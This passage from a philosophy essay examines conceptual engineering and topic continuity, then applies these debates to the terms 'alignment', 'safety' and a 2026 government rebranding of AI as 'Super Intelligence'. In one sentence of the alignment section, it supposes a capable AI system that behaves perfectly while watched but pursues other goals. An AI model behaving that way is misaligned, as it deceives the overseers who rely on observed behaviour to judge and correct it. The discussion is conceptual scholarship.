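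Sawyer could reply that only the meaning of "Latino" changed, while the concept was always of a social group. That would fit her view that reformers are correcting a mistaken theory. She would still have to explain what tied the concept to a social group when the people using it had a biological race in mind. An externalist might also object that "Latino" always applied to the people speakers called Latinos, as "gold" always applied to gold. The extension would then never have been empty, and people would only have given up a false belief. Koch similarly says that, on standard externalist accounts, "fish" did not change its meaning when people learned that whales are not fish. Viktoria Knoll, in *Topics, disputes and ‘going meta’* (2021), also doubts that Sawyer's account improves on the simpler picture it is meant to replace.

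So Sawyer has shown that the "smart" example is a poor model for radical reforms, but not that only concepts could explain why the topic stays the same through such reforms.

### Whether families have changed, or only "family"

Cappelen concludes that if "family" has changed its intension since 1819, then what families are has changed. He means this as a claim about families rather than about the word (the worldly reading), and in the book he extends it to every successful case of conceptual engineering, including "person" and "belief".

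Sawyer objects to Cappelen's claim that reformers can change what a belief is. She says it undermines the continuity he wanted to explain, because if reformers do this, there seems to be no single thing that they and their opponents were both discussing. She also finds the claim hard to understand. At any time "belief" has one meaning, so the sentence "what a belief is has changed" is false if we take it literally. Cappelen agrees, but says that a speaker can use the sentence to say something else that is true. Sawyer can't see what that could be, unless it is a claim about the word.

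Cappelen compares a topic to a law that legislators amend. Suppose a law sets a speed limit of 60, and an amendment lowers it to 50. We can say that the law now forbids driving at 55 but didn't before. Both remarks are about the same law, not its name. In the same way, he says, family is a long-lasting topic, and the meanings of "family" at different times are its stages.

The comparison shows how we could talk about such a change without mentioning any word. It also fits families and marriages, which depend partly on what people recognize as families and marriages. It fits planets much less well. Amending a law changes what is illegal because the law is whatever the legislators enact, but Pluto was the same body after the astronomers voted. Sawyer deliberately discusses belief instead of family for this reason, and the analogy doesn't work as a reply to her there.

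Sawyer also complains that the worldly reading blurs the difference between getting people to accept a definition and getting the definition right. People once held that rape could not occur within marriage, and she thinks they had a false theory of rape. Cappelen can agree that what they said was false, since we can report them as having said that a husband cannot rape his wife. But if what rape is has changed, a defender of the old view could insist that the view was true at the time. Cappelen needs a way to reject that defense, and the comparison with an amended law makes the defense harder to reject.

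### Pinder's semantic norms

Pinder wants to repair the Austerity Framework rather than replace it. He thinks contestation offers a reformer little comfort. An author who worries that her article falls outside a journal's scope won't be reassured to hear that the scope is negotiable. She needs some idea of which articles the editors should accept.

Cappelen proposes a rule that a speaker ought to use an expression when, and only when, she means what it means in her language. In one of his examples, Sara notices the streetlights coming on, overhears a remark about leaves, and says "the leaves are coming on". She has made a semantic mistake, because those words don't mean what she meant. A liar who calls a fake watch a Rolex has not made a semantic mistake, because he uses the word with its proper meaning. Other reasons can outweigh the rule, and reformers will almost certainly have to break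 it for a while, because they start using a word in a new way before its semantic meaning has changed.

Pinder thinks this explains something that Cappelen's comparison with crime in Baltimore leaves out. After the vote, astronomers were right to treat "planet" as having the new definition, whether or not they had changed what the word means, but nobody would be right to treat crime in Baltimore as having already fallen. The difference is that using "planet" with the new definition is a sensible way to try to change its meaning, even though Pinder expects most such attempts to fail.

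He then suggests that we should count a reform as keeping the topic in a given field if the reasons appropriate to that field favor the new meaning strongly enough to outweigh the semantic reason to keep the old one. Astronomers had strong theoretical reasons to redefine "planet", so the new definition kept the topic in astronomy. Those reasons carry no weight in astrology, where the same definition might change the subject.

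Pinder's test gives a reformer more guidance than contestation does, but it reverses the order of Strawson's challenge. Critics wanted to use a change of topic as a reason against a reform. On Pinder's test, we must decide whether there is good enough reason for the new meaning before we can say whether the topic has stayed the same, so the topic can't help us make that decision.

Koch concludes that reformers should stop worrying about topics altogether. The philosopher Kate Manne proposed using "misogyny" for hostile social forces that enforce a patriarchal order, whereas the word's older meaning was individuals' hatred of women. Koch thinks the two meanings are too different for samesaying, in which speakers who use a word differently still say the same thing. But that is no objection to Manne's proposal if she has picked out what people need to think about. Knoll, in *Verbal disputes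 and topic continuity* (2020), goes further, suggesting that the main goal of conceptual engineering should be to change topics for the better, while accepting the risk of merely verbal disputes.

That risk is practical, and a reformer can't dismiss it by giving up the word "topic". McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, recommend keeping the term as a label for several kinds of continuity: whether people still understand each other, whether they can still talk about what mattered to them before, and whether their old inferences still work. How much each matters depends on the conversation. Railton, for instance, proposed to define what is good for a person as, roughly, what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want their actual self to want. People who use "good" to guide their choices will care most about whether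 the new definition can still do that, while people trying to settle a common policy may care more about whether it causes misunderstandings.

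## What the theory implies for "alignment", "safety" and "intelligence"

Cappelen's extensive writing on AI mostly addresses other questions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), he and Josh Dever asked whether the outputs of AI systems mean anything, and adapted externalism to answer. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argued that advanced language models understand, believe and want things. Both works are about whether existing words apply to machines, not whether to change what those words mean. What his theory implies for "alignment", "safety" and "intelligence" therefore has to be inferred, as do the verdicts that Sawyer and Deutsch would give. Two other philosophers, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, have explicitly applied conceptual engineering to "AI safety", but the proposal is theirs, not Cappelen's.

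### Alignment

People who disagree about alignment often disagree about which thing has to be aligned, and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, so a chatbot that invents references is misaligned. Under Social Judiciousness, alignment depends on a system's effects on society, so a recommender system that maximizes clicks as its designers intended is still misaligned if it polarizes its users. Under Takeover Avoidance, alignment depends on what a very capable future system would be optimizing for, so such a system might be misaligned even if it behaves perfectly while people are watching.

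These ideals can conflict, so "This improves alignment" can be true on one conception of alignment and false on another. For example, if researchers get a model to make up fewer facts, it becomes more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that it also becomes more competent, and so more dangerous if it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to researchers who were writing around 2016 about the worry that AI could take over. Other academics and companies then applied it to more everyday problems. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that models whose answers were untruthful, toxic or unhelpful "are not aligned with their users".

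Suppose a company has a rule that it releases only aligned models. One researcher says the new model is aligned, because it reliably does the tasks people give it. Another says it isn't, because it lacks human values. Do they disagree?

As an externalist, Cappelen would deny that either researcher can settle what "aligned" means by intending something by it. The word may have a single meaning in their field that neither fully knows, in which case at most one of them is right. But if usage has split so far that the word has different intensions in their two research communities, both sentences could be true. Cappelen could still say that the researchers disagree about whether the model is aligned, much as Ann and Bob both said that Jill is smart. The causal history supports this, since both uses descend from the same recent term. Whether they count as disagreeing would also depend on who is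 interpreting them. The manager who has to decide on the release can correctly report that she got opposite answers to her question, while a historian of the field might say that the two were talking about different topics.

For Sawyer, whether the researchers disagree depends on whether they share a concept. If they do, they hold rival theories of one property, even if the two theories count entirely different models as aligned. But it seems doubtful that they share one here. The first researcher is assessing behavior that she can measure, and the second is asking what the system cares about, if anything. It is hard to find one objective property that both have been thinking about all along. If there are two concepts, Sawyer should say that the researchers are talking past each other.

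Deutsch could give the simplest verdict, that at least one researcher is using a technical sense or merely a speaker meaning. Once the researchers explain themselves, they may find they agree that the model is reliable and lacks human values.

Deutsch's answer is probably the most useful to the researchers, who can check it by trying to state their views without the word "aligned". But they may still disagree about whether to release the model. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, they were arguing about this all along, because the company had made the decision depend on a word. The company would do better to list the properties it requires. Jha and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use narrower concepts for particular harms and clearly separate alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure.

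Explaining what one means only helps people who hear the explanation. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many AI terms combine a narrow technical sense with a broad familiar one, and that companies and researchers benefit from this. To the public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people. In practice it usually refers to a proxy, such as training a model on people's preferences. A developer can announce that its model is aligned, benefit from the reassurance this gives, and fall back on the technical sense if anyone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". They don't think it requires an intention to deceive, because the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

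This makes Deutsch's relaxed view of added technical senses harder to accept. Giving "aligned" a technical sense may be easy, but most people who hear the word will never see the definition. The public is responding to what "aligned" ordinarily means, so this isn't quite a lexical effect. LaCroix and colleagues analyze published examples and don't test what listeners understood, so their work doesn't show how often people are misled.

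### Safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition of "AI safety" that they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

The Safety Conception sounds obvious, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would agree with it if asked. In practice, though, researchers and organizations often treat work on biased algorithms, misinformation or privacy as marginal to AI safety or outside it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch using Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which actually guides them; the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept of AI safety. They blame the mismatch on the habits of describing the field's goal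 in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause and treating the field as a branch of safety engineering.

They care about the boundary because it affects who gets funding, whom researchers read, and which experts governments consult. On their proposal, a funder choosing between a project on discriminatory software and one on AI-assisted terrorism would ask how much good each would do, rather than which is really AI safety.

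That is surely a better question, but the definition doesn't help answer it and may hide conflicts of the kind that Jha and colleagues describe. It classifies projects by their aims, so an attempt to reduce misinformation counts as safety research even if it makes a takeover more likely. People who work mainly on takeover also have some reason to want a word for their own problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that these people can say "catastrophic risk". This is a good reply, but it shows that the dispute is partly about who gets to use the word "safety", which attracts money and attention that a more precise label might not.

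Whatever the proposal's merits, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own evidence is discouraging about whether anyone will adopt it. If researchers already profess something like the Safety Conception and still apply "AI safety" more narrowly, publishing the definition again is unlikely to change much. An externalist might even say that the term already means what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to mean, and that people who leave out research on bias are misapplying it. In that case the meaning wouldn't need to change, but nearly all the practical work of getting people to apply the term correctly would remain.

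That work is ordinary institutional reform, which people know something about. A funder can put the broad definition into its next call for proposals, and a conference can invite papers on both kinds of harm. But reformers can't count on institutions to keep using the word "safety". In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither change bears on whether the Safety Conception is a good definition.

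### Intelligence

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can rely only on arguments, but in September 2026 a far more powerful reformer, Donald Trump, tried to rename the whole technology. He had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025 (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). That September he polled his followers on alternatives. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls, according to Walker (2026) in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, but he chose "Super Intelligence". On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would use the new name from then on, and that he hoped the rest of the world's would too. He added, "Let's see if I have any power. Maybe I do, and maybe I don't."

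The same day, an official told staff in the State Department bureau that handles the United Nations to replace the old term in their documents, as Lee (2026) reported in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. A week later, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its main provision is that the executive branch "shall use the terms 'Super Intelligence' and 'SI'" instead of the old ones, to the extent the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting.

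Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal statute already calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that pursues objectives people have set by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its environment. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies the law covers. That could change later, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

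So far, Trump's order has changed the word but kept its intension, the reverse of what astronomers did in 2006 when they redefined "planet". The Genesis Mission, a federal science program, illustrates the order's change. In November 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) described it as an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)" in research. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, calls the same program an "SI-for-Science initiative".

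Trump's stated reason is accuracy. He says that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the order adds that today's most advanced systems far exceed what people had in mind when the old term was introduced. That might justify a new word for those systems, but the definition also covers software that recommends films, for which "super" is inaccurate.

A better explanation is that the campaign relies on lexical effects. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described it as part of an effort to shift the narrative, and Walker pointed out that it came amid protests over data centers and fears about jobs. The old name was marketing too. LaCroix and colleagues recall that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. Neither the campaign nor McCarthy's coinage settled what "intelligence"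 means when applied to a machine. Some researchers mean competence at a task, and others the power to optimize for an outcome.

The new name already had a meaning. "Superintelligence", usually written as one word, refers to an intellect that surpasses human abilities. Walker asked the White House whether Trump had meant to invoke this idea and got no immediate response. The two terms differ only in capital letters and a space, so they sound the same when spoken. The overlap could cause trouble in legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the older sense would stop companies from building machines that outthink people, but in the order's sense would also ban the film recommendations.

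The order therefore makes glosslighting very easy, though LaCroix and colleagues wrote before the order existed. A company could tell the public that it sells Super Intelligence and, if challenged, point to a federal definition that almost any AI product meets.

The executive branch has mostly complied with the change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), but the old term keeps turning up. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its program on AI supply chains, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. When the Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Outside the executive branch, the governor of California ordered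 state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near the high bar set by the older word "superintelligence".

Companies are divided over whether to replace "AI" with "SI". The Korean journalist Moon Young-soo (2026), in *AI 대신 SI* ("SI instead of AI"), found that SpaceX had switched to "SI" in its third-quarter report, while Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI" in their results announcements. Microsoft used "AI" in its earnings announcement but "SI" eight times in its letter to shareholders. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company's robots weren't yet using any advanced "AI or SI". Mark Zuckerberg also used the new term, but this is weaker evidence of a change in vocabulary, because Meta had been promising people "personal superintelligence" since 2025.

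These counts come from a handful of documents, and most of the companies have strong reasons to please the government. In October Trump wrote that the White House would regard anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" as the enemy. Perhaps the best evidence about everyone else is his complaint in late November that a presenter on Fox News, a network friendly to him, kept saying "Artificial". He announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "SI". Tangermann (2026), in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*, concluded that practically nobody uses "SI". That is too strong, since some companies do, but Trump would hardly need a rule if the term were spreading on its own. The commission regulates securities markets, so a rule would presumably cover companies' filings and not television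 presenters.

Trump can change official wording, then, though the old term survives even there. His influence on general usage has been much smaller, and it is strongest among people who depend on him. He may not have changed any meaning at all. In a federal document, "Super Intelligence" now has a stipulated technical sense, but Deutsch would regard that kind of stipulation as easy and unexciting. Elsewhere "superintelligence" still means what it did. If everybody started calling chatbots and spam filters SI, the older meaning might fade over the years, and people who wanted to discuss machines that surpass us would have to find another word. Nobody seems to have planned that, and Cappelen's theory would lead us to expect such side effects, but two months is far too short a time to see whether this one will happen.

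### A small field and the general public

A few thousand researchers might do better than a president, since they only need to persuade one another. They read the same papers, and their referees can insist on definitions. Jha and colleagues suggest that the field could organize conferences and reviewer pools around the different ideals of alignment, so that reviewers would use the word in the same sense as the authors they review. Koch recommends this middle course, in which a whole field shares a speaker meaning.

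The history of "alignment" suggests that such control doesn't last, since much larger groups soon took over the term. LaCroix and colleagues observe that AI terms tend to move quickly from technical papers into popular vocabulary. Once that happens, a field's conventions apply only to its own members.

Journalists are a case in between. They write for the public, but many of them follow the same authority. In September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook reminded them not to write about AI systems as if they were people, as Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Such guidance can change what newspapers print fairly quickly, but readers can still say that a chatbot thinks.

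Whether the concept is generic or specific also matters. "Alignment" and "safety" are generic. They cover many problems, and people outside the field have their own uses for them. "Takeover Avoidance" is specific, and it has almost no earlier uses that could conflict with a new definition. Few outsiders have any reason to borrow it, so the researchers who use it have a fair chance of keeping its meaning fixed. But they would give up the advantages of the familiar word. A developer gains little by advertising that its model has passed a takeover avoidance test, and a researcher who wants a minister's attention will be tempted to go back to "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't easily switch to a specific term either, because they want researchers on bias and privacy to be included when politicians ask for advice about AI safety, and "AI safety" is the term politicians know.
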